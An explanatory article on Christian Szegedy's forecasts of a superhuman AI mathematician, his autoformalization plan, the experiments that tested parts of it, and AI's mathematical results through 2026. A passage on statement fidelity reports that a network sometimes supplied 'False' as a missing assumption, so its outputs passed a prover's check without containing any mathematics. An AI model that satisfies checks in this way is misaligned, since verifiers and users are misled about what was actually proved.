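# Christian Szegedy on superhuman AI mathematicians and verified AI reasoning

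## Szegedy's career and the forecasts he made

Christian Szegedy is a mathematician and machine-learning researcher known in his field for work on image recognition. Outside the field, he is known for predicting in 2019 that a computer system would match or exceed the problem-solving ability of the best human mathematicians within a decade. In 2022 he moved the date up to 2026, as Siobhan Roberts reported in *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (The New York Times, 2023). He also proposed that machines could get there by learning to translate mathematics from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check step by step, becoming strong reasoners in the process. He has since argued that the same checking could make the reasoning of AI systems trustworthy.

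The prediction was still a point of reference seven years later. In July 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps that dates from 1939. Fortune (2026) presented the result as a sign that language models might eventually become the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had "warned" of. "Warned" is an odd word here, since Szegedy wrote about such a machine as something to build. People had reason to take him seriously, because by 2019 he had already helped invent several standard deep learning techniques.

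### From chip design to theorem proving

Szegedy went to school in Hungary, in a special class with eight hours of mathematics a week, and spent much of his youth on competition problems, according to 新智元's *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判：两千年英雄史彻底落幕* (2026), a Chinese news report about him. He took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Bonn. TWIML AI's *Christian Szegedy*, a short biography on a podcast's site, says his early research concerned "timing-driven placement and synthesis" of computer chips. Synthesis turns a description of what a circuit should compute into a network of logic gates. Placement gives each component a position on the chip, and timing-driven placement looks for positions that let every signal arrive on time. There are finitely many possible layouts, but far too many to try one by one, so this is a problem of combinatorial optimization.

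He then spent more than twelve years at Google, according to the notes to a podcast interview, TFS's *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk*. He did early work on locating objects in photographs and estimating the pose of human bodies, then designed the Inception network, which won the 2014 round of ImageNet, the main contest in image recognition, according to the *Leadership* page of AletheAI, a company he co-founded. Earlier networks typically applied filters of one size at each layer. An Inception module applies small, medium and large filters to the same input in parallel and joins the results, so the network can pick up fine and coarse detail at once. It compresses the input first to reduce the computation the larger filters need.

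Batch normalization, which he invented with a colleague, addresses a difficulty in training. As a deep network learns, the numbers passing between its layers drift in size, and training becomes slow or unstable. The method takes the values that one unit produces across a small batch of training examples, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and replaces each value x with

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

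where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β for itself. The original paper explained the gain in speed by the steadier inputs that each layer receives. Szegedy no longer believes that explanation, according to the notes to The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), a podcast episode from May of that year. The method works all the same.

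He also helped discover adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in ways that make a neural network err. In 2016 he turned to mathematics and co-wrote DeepMath, which TWIML AI credits as the first demonstration that large neural networks help with theorem proving on a large scale. DeepMath used a network to pick, from a large library, the known facts most likely to help prove a given statement. A conventional proving program then used those facts to look for a proof.

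Szegedy's impressive record shows that he could tell early which methods would work, and that he had often built them himself. It is weaker evidence that he could predict when a result would come if nobody knew how to reach it, and he had three years of experience with theorem proving when he tried.

In 2023 he became one of the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that six of the twelve had left by February 2026. Szegedy left in February 2025 because, according to The Information Bottleneck, he wanted to work on formal mathematics. By September 2025 he was chief scientist at Morph Labs, an AI company working on machine-checked reasoning.

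His position after that is less clear. TFS calls him the founder of Math, Inc. and chief scientist at Morph Labs, and The Information Bottleneck placed him at Math, Inc. in May 2026. Math, Inc. builds Gauss, a system that, according to Scientific American, turned a research paper on sphere packing into about 120,000 lines of machine-checkable code. AletheAI lists Szegedy as co-founder and chief executive, with the physicist Michael R. Douglas as chief scientist. The listing is undated, so it is unclear whether Szegedy has left Math, Inc. or holds both posts. The work at either company would be much the same. *AI for math and science, built by scientists* says that AletheAI plans to begin with libraries of machine-verified mathematics. Szegedy has made his forecasts since 2025 as a founder whose business depends on their being roughly right, whereas in 2019 he was a researcher at Google with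 no company of his own to promote.

### Formal proof and autoformalization

A formal proof is written in a precise logical language so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians write these proofs using software called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle or HOL Light.

Take the sentence "zero plus any whole number is that number". In Lean it becomes `∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n`, or "for every natural number n, 0 + n equals n". The claim looks too obvious to need a proof, but Lean's definition of addition consists of only two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1, and neither directly settles what happens when the zero stands on the left. So the proof has to go by induction:

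- For n = 0, the rule n + 0 = n gives 0 + 0 = 0.
- Suppose that 0 + k = k for some number k. The rule for k + 1 gives 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1, and by the supposition the right-hand side is k + 1. The claim therefore passes from each number to the next.

The kernel is the small program within the proof assistant that checks these steps, and it is the only part that has to be trusted. Users rarely spell out every step. They write scripts of "tactics", commands such as "use induction on n", which generate the elementary steps. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, the draft that contains his first forecast, Szegedy (2019) stressed that because the kernel is small and does not change, programmers can build arbitrarily complicated tools on it without endangering the correctness of the proofs. A faulty tool, including a faulty neural network, may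 fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a false step past a sound kernel.

The obstacle to formalizing mathematics is the labour it takes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Szegedy concluded that without a great deal of automation, people were highly unlikely to formalize a significant portion of mathematics in the coming decades. Autoformalization would automate the work by translating mathematics from ordinary language into formal statements and proofs. In the example above, a system would receive the English sentence and return the Lean statement and the induction.

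It could also return the wrong statement. If it had written `∀ n : Nat, n + 0 = n`, the kernel would have correctly accepted a one-line proof, but that proof would not have proved the original sentence. The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the meaning of the original sentence (statement fidelity).

### The forecasts, 2019 to 2026

In the draft, dated July 2019, Szegedy wrote that "in the next decade, we will see machines to surpass humans" in general reasoning, and that the best chance of this lay in "creating a super-human mathematician first via autoformalization". The ten-year forecast was therefore broader than the claim that became famous. It covered reasoning of every kind, and the superhuman mathematician was a step towards that, due before mid-2029.

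Szegedy set no formal test for how good an AI mathematician would have to be, but he came close to one when he asked whether an AI could ever learn to reason as well as the best humans in "most established domains of mathematics". He added that a system engineered for strong results in one area would not count as a general-purpose reasoner. By that standard, proving a single famous theorem would show little, because the AI would need breadth. He also expected superhuman problem solving to follow "very soon after" autoformalization succeeded. Human mathematicians would then turn from solving puzzles to posing questions and directing the machines.

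The version he published in 2020 is more cautious. A student quoted its central sentence on the mailing list of the proof assistant Agda. In it, Szegedy expected automated systems "to rival humans" at general reasoning "in the coming years". He had replaced "surpass" with "rival" and the decade with "the coming years". These changes make the published forecast hard to prove wrong, so anyone checking his timing has to use the draft or his later statements.

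Szegedy had allowed ten years for all of mathematics, but at least one practitioner looking at the same tools expected much slower progress. Replying to the student in *Agda and machine learning*, mechvel (2020) observed that chess grandmasters consult programs, while no mathematician would ask a program how to attack a theorem. Provers of the day could show that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, or that multiplication of whole numbers gives the same result in either order. mechvel thought they could not prove that two standard methods of sorting a list always agree, and expected powerful provers for algebra to take about 20 to 40 years.

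Szegedy then brought his forecast forward. Roberts reported that he did so in 2022 and that the new target was 2026. 新智元 instead reported that in 2024 he brought the date forward by three years, in a post on X to which Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about AI, replied that he was less optimistic. Roberts's article appeared in 2023, so Szegedy must have changed the forecast before 2024, and the post was probably a restatement. The timing counts in his favour because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so a forecast revised that year owed little or nothing to the excitement that followed.

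He has said less about dates since then. In September 2025 he gave an interview to the podcast TWIML AI, which summarised it in *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). He described formal mathematics as a source of reliable training data for models "capable of surpassing human scientists in specialized domains". The summary mentions his predictions for superintelligence but gives no year for them. "Specialized domains" is also narrower than general reasoning, the subject of the 2019 draft, but the phrase describes what the data would make possible and doesn't necessarily mean he has narrowed his forecast.

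In May 2026, with seven months left in the target year, Szegedy talked to The Information Bottleneck about what was still missing for a superhuman AI mathematician. The episode's notes list better verification and a much larger repository of formalized mathematics. Another part of the interview covered enlarging Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Those are large gaps to close in seven months. Szegedy also predicted that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, would not be the dominant design in five years, which would be 2031.

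In the autumn he published a long essay on X about the future of mathematics, which 新智元 summarised in Chinese on October 6. According to the summary, he considers AI mathematics to be at an early stage, even though AI systems had by then resolved several well-known conjectures and he could have declared his forecast fulfilled. He compares mathematicians to explorers who climb rocks by hand in an unmapped jungle, and AI to an aeroplane that has landed on a few rocks no one had climbed but is roughly at the stage of the Wright brothers' twelve-second first flight. He expects the machines to become cheap and common, and mathematics to grow into an industry on which the other sciences rest. He wrote that universities and journals will look much the same for a few years, but that what they reward will shift from solving hard problems to choosing which areas to explore, directing the machines and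 explaining what they find.

The comparison implies that AI in mathematics has only just begun, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast for 2026 that it would be superior to the best human mathematicians across most of their subject. Szegedy may mean that AI already surpasses them at some tasks but has barely started on what it will eventually do, which would make the two claims consistent. He warned readers against treating today's limits as fixed. He wrote that people who say AI cannot pose conjectures, build theories or explain results are describing the models of the previous spring.

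### The wager with Chollet

Szegedy is also said to have bet on the later date with François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and was one of his co-authors on DeepMath. According to 新智元, the two discussed a bet in a conversation with others on X in February 2024, and Szegedy's side was that a superhuman AI mathematician would appear before June 2026. The Information Bottleneck describes the bet as made and gives the deadline only as 2026.

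The forecasts are well documented, but the terms of this wager are not. Neither account gives a stake, a test for "superhuman" or a winner, and a discussion about betting doesn't establish that a bet was made. The difference between the two deadlines would matter a good deal in settling it. Of the AI results from 2026 that 新智元 lists, only one came before June, OpenAI's refutation in May of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July, and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September. A deadline at the end of December would have let Szegedy cite all of these results, while a June deadline would have limited him to the geometry result and whatever else AI could do by the spring.

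## The argument that autoformalization leads to a superhuman mathematician

Mathematicians have written an enormous amount of mathematics in ordinary language, but only a minuscule part of it exists in a form that a proof assistant can check. A machine learning to prove theorems can either explore on its own from the small formal library or learn to read the mathematics written in ordinary language. Szegedy argued in the 2019 draft that learning to read makes the task easier, even though it seems to add to a task that is already hard.

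### Why a prover would have to read

The program AlphaZero surpassed human players at chess, shogi and go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. A machine exploring mathematics alone has no such opponent. It could derive true statements from axioms forever, nearly all of them pointless, and nobody knows how to define "interesting" precisely enough to steer it. Szegedy saw three further problems with a system that explores only formal mathematics. Measuring its ability would take a wide range of formalized problems, which is missing. It would build up its own definitions, and the result would resemble "alien mathematics" that people could hardly decipher. Before it could work in any new field, someone would have to formalize that field by hand.

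Written mathematics avoids these difficulties because it contains a vast stock of statements that people have already found worth proving. It also allows translation and proving to improve each other. Each new translation gives the prover more to practise on, and a better prover can fill larger gaps in written arguments. Alemi, Chollet and colleagues (2016) had already observed in *DeepMath* that a strong prover can filter candidate translations, while a good translator would supply the facts and proofs from which a prover learns. Szegedy went further and claimed that a single system that learns both skills would be easier to build than a system for either one alone.

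A machine that reads mathematics can go on to surpass mathematicians if it learns to prove theorems by trial and error, much as AlphaZero surpassed human players. It isn't limited to the proofs in its human training texts, because a proof assistant accepts any valid proof, even one that no person has thought of. Szegedy thinks the skill would also be general, because mathematical reasoning covers anything that people can state precisely, from computer programs to physical models.

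The draft offers the least evidence for the step to superhuman ability. AlphaZero never ran out of opponents at its own level, but a prover that has worked through the human literature needs new problems of the right difficulty, which again raises the question of what is interesting. Szegedy expected people to keep posing the questions. That is a reasonable answer, though it makes the machine less independent than the comparison with AlphaZero suggests. In the 2020 version, Szegedy also weakened the claim for autoformalization, calling it "a promising path" to general reasoning rather than perhaps "the most promising path".

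### The algorithm

Szegedy thought the obvious design, which combines a translator with a prover, would be "brittle, hard to engineer and unlikely to work". In this design, the translator proposes several formal versions of a sentence, and the prover tries them until one works. Translation is hard because written mathematics depends heavily on context. A paper may rely on definitions in a textbook that it only cites, use the same notation in subtly different senses, or contain small errors that readers correct without noticing.

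In his alternative, the translator never writes a formal statement. It only estimates where one would lie in an embedding space. An embedding turns a statement into a list of n numbers, which one can picture as a point, and training arranges the points so that statements with similar meanings lie close together. The system then works in a cycle:

1. A network e maps each formal statement s to a point e(s). It could learn this from premise selection, the fact-picking task that DeepMath had tackled.
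2. A network a takes the image of a printed page p and outputs a point a(p) in the same space. This is an estimate of e(t), where t is the correct formal version of the text, which the system does not yet have. Szegedy preferred images to text because formulas and diagrams carry so much of the content.
3. Exploration starts from theorems that the system has already proved. Rules of inference, such as rewriting part of a formula by means of a known equation, turn them into new theorems. A network g takes the current theorem and a target point a(p) as input, and picks the rule and the other theorems to use with it. Its reward depends on how close the new theorem comes to a target.
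4. When a new theorem s lands close to a target, so that e(s) ≈ a(p), and s is not trivial, the system accepts s as the formal version of page p.
5. The matched pairs serve as training data for a. The record of which theorems helped to derive which others retrains e, the rewards retrain g, and the cycle begins again with a larger stock of theorems.

Suppose a page contains the sentence "the square of an odd integer is odd". The translator only has to place it near statements about squares and odd numbers. A rough estimate may be enough, because a sentence usually has several correct formal versions, which should lie close together. With luck, exploration from the definition of "odd" would derive the formal theorem, and the match would then improve the translator. Failed searches are useful too, because training can treat whatever theorem the explorer reaches as if it had been the target,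 a technique called hindsight experience replay.

Szegedy would accept a crude translator that matches words for the first round. The initial formal library would contain fewer than a thousand definitions, so people could list the English terms for each by hand. He also had a few hundred matching statements from the book on the Kepler conjecture and its formal proof, which he judged too few for training but useful as a test.

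He listed four ways in which a system of this general kind could fail:

- The first translator is too weak to set off the feedback loop.
- The filter lets mistranslations through, the translator trains on them, and every round makes it worse.
- The translator produces masses of incorrect statements that the prover can never verify, and progress stops.
- The system formalizes much of one field but never manages to cross into another.

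He made this list for the obvious design and admitted that it was hard to rule out every item for his own. Exploration avoids the flood of unprovable statements because everything it produces is already a theorem. It should also help in a new field, where the basic facts are easy to find. If matches became rare, the system could accept more distant ones, but he noted that this might become risky in the long run. Looser matching lets in more mistranslations, and proving a mistranslated statement does not reveal the error.

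### Statement fidelity: a worked example

A correct Lean version of the sentence about odd squares is

`∀ n : ℤ, Odd n → Odd (n ^ 2)`

or "for every integer n, if n is odd, then n² is odd". The proof is short. If n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd.

Now suppose that the textbook had said "let n be even" a few lines earlier, about something else, and that the translator wrongly carried this over:

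`∀ n : ℤ, Odd n → Even n → Odd (n ^ 2)`

This version also has a proof. The hypotheses give n = 2k + 1 and n = 2m, so 2(m − k) = 1, which is impossible for integers. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the claim that n² is odd, so the kernel rightly accepts the proof. It would also accept a proof of "n² is even" or "0 = 1" from the same hypotheses. The theorem is useless, because to apply it to 3, someone would first have to prove that 3 is even.

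For such cases, Szegedy proposed having the prover try to prove the candidate without the facts that the surrounding text points to. An easy success suggests a bad translation. The test would work here because the proof from the contradiction never squares anything. He also suggested translating the formal statement back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original. Still, he counted the filter among the weakest points of the proposal. One difficulty is that a stronger prover will also find more of the correct translations easy, which makes an easy proof a less reliable sign of a bad translation.

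The problem soon appeared in practice. In *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training*, Rabe, Lee and colleagues (2020) had a network supply the missing assumption of a theorem, then checked whether a prover could prove the completed statement. The network sometimes supplied "False". "If False, then X" is provable for every X, so these answers passed the check without containing any mathematics.

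### Experiments on parts of the plan, 2016 to 2023

Szegedy and his colleagues never built the whole system, but their papers tested many of its parts, starting with the prover. DeepMath drew its facts from the Mizar library, a collection of nearly 58,000 formally proved theorems. Alemi and colleagues proved 67.9% of about 2,700 test theorems with their best combination of networks, compared with 65.1% for a method that relied on hand-made features. The lead was small, and the test included only theorems that automatic provers could already prove given the right facts. The more important result was that the networks learned from raw formulas, without hand-made features. The old and new methods together proved 80.9%, so the networks were finding proofs that the older method missed.

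Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy (2017) then published *HolStep*, a dataset of proof steps in higher-order logic, which is richer than the logic DeepMath's prover could handle. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) lists DeepMath and HolStep as the seminal works on premise selection.

Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019), in *HOList*, built an environment for training provers on the proof assistant HOL Light, with 29,462 theorems. Their prover, DeepHOL, chooses one of 41 tactics and the earlier theorems to use with it, applies them, and repeats this on whatever remains to be proved. It proved 32.65% of the validation theorems when it learned by imitating human proofs, and 38.9% when it also learned from its own successful proofs.

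A year later, in the talk *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy (2020) reported further progress with networks that process formulas as graphs. Imitating human proofs now reached 50%, and a version that learned without any human proofs reached 56%. This supports his argument about data rather well, because the system could do without human proofs but still needed human statements to practise on, which autoformalization would supply.

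Lee, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) tested the embedding space separately in *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space*. They trained networks to predict where a formula would land in a 1,024-dimensional space after a rewrite, without working out the new formula. They then chained the predictions and checked at each step whether the predicted point could still be used to tell which further rewrites would succeed. After four steps the results were much worse than at the start but still clearly better than the baselines, although the networks had been trained only on single steps. So a point can carry some of a formula's meaning through a short chain of reasoning. The experiment used only formal statements, so it left open whether a page of a book could be mapped to the right point.

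Other papers described ways to get more out of scarce formal data. The skip-tree task, already sketched in the draft, hides one part of a formula and trains a network to restore it. Rabe and colleagues reported that networks trained this way gave exact answers for about 96% of questions about the types of expressions, 41% of missing assumptions and up to 47% of missing sides of equations. Networks trained to restore arbitrary stretches of symbols, not necessarily complete expressions, got less than 4% of the assumptions and equations right. Some answers that differed from the original were provable and new, and a prover later used most of the new theorems made by filling in assumptions.

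In *LIME*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021) first trained a network on generated, meaningless strings instead of mathematics. Each example consisted of a rule such as A\*A+B=C, a substitution for its letters and the result, and the network was trained to recover any one of the three from the other two. Two hours of this training on a single graphics processor raised accuracy at filling in a missing step of an Isabelle proof from 20.4% to 26.9%, and on a similar test in Lean from 15.5% to 29.8%.

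One of Szegedy's main reasons for distrusting direct translation was that the definition a reader needs may be many pages back. In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a memory of up to 262,000 tokens (word fragments) in which it can look up earlier passages. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. On Isabelle proofs, a memory of 8,192 tokens cut perplexity from 3.09 to 2.19. Much of that gain came simply from seeing more text, since a model without the memory reached 2.39 when it could read 2,048 tokens at once instead of 512.

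In *Magnushammer* (2023), Szegedy and his co-authors returned to premise selection, this time using a transformer pretrained on a large general collection of text. One stage selects candidate facts and another reranks them, then Isabelle's tactics try to complete the proof. The paper compares this method with Sledgehammer, Isabelle's established tool for the same job.

### Direct translation after all

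The most important experiment for the plan went against its central design choice. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy, simply asked language models to translate competition problems into Isabelle. They used Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code. Neither had special training for the task, and the largest library of Isabelle proofs would have made up less than 0.18% of Codex's training data.

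The researchers used few-shot prompting. They gave the model a few problems in English, each with its Isabelle version, followed by a new problem in English, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. Competition problems usually call for an answer, but a theorem has to be a claim, so the researchers added each problem's answer to its text.

They checked 150 of Codex's translations by hand and found 38 perfect, or 25.3%. In a separate case study, Codex correctly translated a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex assumed such a function and made "False" the conclusion. The example also shows how delicate filtering is, because the hypotheses are contradictory, as in the bad translation about odd squares, but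 here the contradiction is what the problem asks us to prove.

The most common error was failing to match an informal concept to its formal definition. Given a problem about a "linear function", Codex wrote `linear f` as though Isabelle already defined the term as it was used in the problem. It got the problem right once the prompt included an example that explained what a line is. Inconsistent or missing assumptions affected 26 of the 150 translations. Larger models translated much better. Of three PaLM models, only the largest, with 540 billion parameters, could translate a school problem about girls lining up in rows.

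Wu and colleagues then tested whether such imperfect translations were of any use. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results were at least valid Isabelle. A separate neural prover tried to prove these statements, and the researchers retrained it on the proofs it found. It proved 782 in the first round and 1,011 in the second. They measured the effect on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems that people had formalized:

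| Prover | Share of miniF2F test problems proved |
|---|---|
| Before training on translations | 29.9% |
| After one round | 34.0% |
| After two rounds | 35.2% |

The previous record was 29.6%. This was the first half of Szegedy's feedback loop at work, with translation making a prover better.

The training worked even though most of the translations were probably flawed. If the sample checked by hand was typical, only about 1,000 of the 3,908 were perfect, so more than two thirds of the statements that the prover practised on did not quite match their originals. A prover can still learn from a valid proof of a mistranslated statement. The gain therefore shows that the translations made good exercises, but it is much weaker evidence that the model understood the problems. The experiment also left out the other half of the loop, in which better proving leads to better translation. Codex stayed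 the same throughout, so there was no risk of it being trained on its own mistakes. The second round added much less than the first, so the result falls short of open-ended improvement.

This result counts against only part of the draft. Szegedy had predicted that direct translation was unlikely to work, and three years later he co-wrote the paper in which it worked a quarter of the time. He had assumed that a direct translator would need a large set of matched examples, but general training on text and code replaced most of them. His concern about context still applied. Competition problems are short and self-contained, and Isabelle already had most of the definitions they need. When the researchers tried the more advanced statement that any product of compact spaces is compact, Codex confused products of spaces with products of sets and numbers. Only later systems, such as Gauss, could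 handle longer texts.

### What survived of the plan

Later work dropped the page images, the matching of points and the exploration outwards from known theorems. In July 2020, Szegedy still listed images and hindsight experience replay among his ideas for the future. The first idea on that list, training large models on all available mathematics, formal and informal, was the closest to what worked. In the 2022 system, the translator writes a formal statement and the prover searches for a proof of it, which is very nearly the "obvious" design that he had rejected.

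The reasons for building such a system have held up better than its original design. Human mathematics still supplies the problems, a proof assistant still checks the answers, and the prover is still trained on the proofs that pass. Szegedy had also proposed translating formal statements back into ordinary language, both for training and for catching errors, and this proved feasible. Wu and colleagues found 29 of 38 such translations more or less correct, though by a looser standard than they applied to translations into formal language. In the draft, Szegedy favoured the proof assistants HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle and remarked that Lean did not yet have a significant library, but by 2026 he was talking about enlarging Lean's. This change does not weaken the argument, because he had also written that the choice of proof assistant should make little difference.

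## What had happened by December 2026

In the summer of 2025, AI models matched the world's best high-school mathematics competitors. By the end of 2026, they had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Whether this fulfils Szegedy's forecast depends on the task, because solving a known problem, writing a first-rate paper and deciding what is worth studying are different skills. Szegedy could also have been right about when the progress would come but wrong that formalization would produce it.

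### Solving famous problems

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the counterexample Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced in July has determinant −2 at every point but sends three different points to the same place. No map can therefore reverse it. The counterexample was hard to find but takes only routine algebra to check.

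On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Fast search could explain a single counterexample, but it doesn't explain these results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems, 63% of them solved in full and another 27% in special cases. Only 78 of the 372 were solved by counterexample. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues priced, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000.

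The October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers s. Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood family, all its zeros have real part exactly 1/2. This implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x · log x. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that the real parts of all the zeros are at most some fixed number below 1. Even this had seemed like "complete science fiction" to Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). On November 20, six weeks after the October proof, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

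*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

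OpenAI's model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given, which is less than one in ten, though no human mathematician has solved nearly that many. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to tell how much help the model had with the others. Alpöge and Claude worked together on the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

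None of this changes the verdict much. The best-known version of Szegedy's forecast was about problem-solving ability, and AI passed the best human mathematicians at solving famous open problems in 2026, the year he had named. The results were also as broad as he had asked for.

### Writing papers as good as the best

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet that tests this better than anything Szegedy proposed. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers comparable to the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt, who is also the judge, gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, which made the bet worth taking only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%. In early 2026, before the Jacobian counterexample and the October release, he wrote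 in the essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* that he now expected to lose.

The October results moved the evidence further against him. At the prices Leech and colleagues estimated, cost is no longer much of an obstacle, and they put at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that two of the solutions used his trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said the two problems were as far apart as they could be. Seeing that a method will work in a distant field is a large part of what makes a good research paper.

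The AI proofs were reasonably reliable. OpenAI had withdrawn three by October 10, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for mathematics at this level. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes a smaller test in June, in which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten difficult problems. Four AI systems together earned a passing grade on seven of the problems.

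A great paper also explains its result, and the record on explanation is weaker. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the counterexample "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The Riemann proof was released as code without an explanatory paper, and it had a human guide, so it would be a poor candidate for Litt's bet. The quasi-Riemann proof is a better candidate. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had unpacked it by mid-October, which set it apart from other recent AI proofs.

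By December, AI had produced results as important as those in the best human papers, but often without the exposition. On this reading, Szegedy's forecast was close to true, and under Litt's bet AI has three more years to fulfil the rest of it.

### Choosing questions and building theories

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has promoted Lean among mathematicians for years, told Roytburg in July that people had tried to get machines to ask questions "and they're abysmal". He said the questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. He added that the great problems are named after the people who posed them, because finding the right question takes a brilliant mathematician.

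Buzzard is enthusiastic about AI in mathematics, which gives his criticism weight, but it may not stay true for long. In the same interview he said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible-sounding text, and AI overcame that limit within months. But in posing questions, AI has made no advance comparable to the Riemann proof. The celebrated results of 2026 answered questions that people had asked, some of them more than a century ago. A new idea inside a proof is also not yet a theory, which other mathematicians have to be able to use and extend.

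In September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, issued the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They therefore accepted the part of Szegedy's forecast that has held up best, but disputed its importance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson welcomed the AI results much more warmly, but he too wanted to keep human understanding central. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many new things with them.

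By December 2026, AI was not superhuman at choosing mathematical questions or building theories. Szegedy's 2019 draft had left the choice of questions to people. If "the best human mathematicians" means those who open up new fields, the forecast was still unfulfilled.

### Informal reasoning took the lead

For a while, competition results supported Szegedy's approach. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of AlphaProof, a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. DeepMind had trained AlphaProof on a huge number of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, much as Szegedy had proposed.

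A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems, writing their solutions in ordinary language. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to that July, when mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began trying them. In a later interview, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt still considered an Olympiad gold medal a good baseline for what AI could do.

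Most of the research results whose history is public followed the same order, with the argument first and the formal proof afterwards:

- In May 2026, human mathematicians read and vouched for OpenAI's refutation of the unit distance conjecture before anyone had formalized it.
- Alpöge announced the Jacobian counterexample on a Sunday, and somebody had checked it in Lean by the time Buzzard woke up in London on Monday.
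- In August, OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open problems. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model formalized them afterwards, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.
- Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof.

This is strong evidence that the models could find new mathematics without a proof assistant checking each step. It is weaker evidence about how they acquired the ability, because the AI companies have disclosed little about the training, and a model that answers in English may have been trained on problems whose solutions Lean checked.

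### From Morph Labs to Math, Inc.

Szegedy's own companies also worked on autoformalization. In June 2025 Morph Labs used a system called Trinity to formalize a theorem of N. G. de Bruijn about the abc conjecture. For whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor, the conjecture limits how far c can exceed the product of the distinct primes that divide the three numbers. De Bruijn's theorem shows that exceptions are rare. The proof took about 3,500 lines of Lean, and people supplied a detailed written guide.

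Three months later Math, Inc. announced that Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem in about three weeks. This theorem bounds the error in estimating the number of primes up to x by a constant times x · exp(−c√(log x)), for some positive c. Mathematicians proved it long ago, and its bound is much looser than the one the Riemann hypothesis would imply. The code had about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions, and was produced with what Math, Inc. called "targeted human scaffolding".

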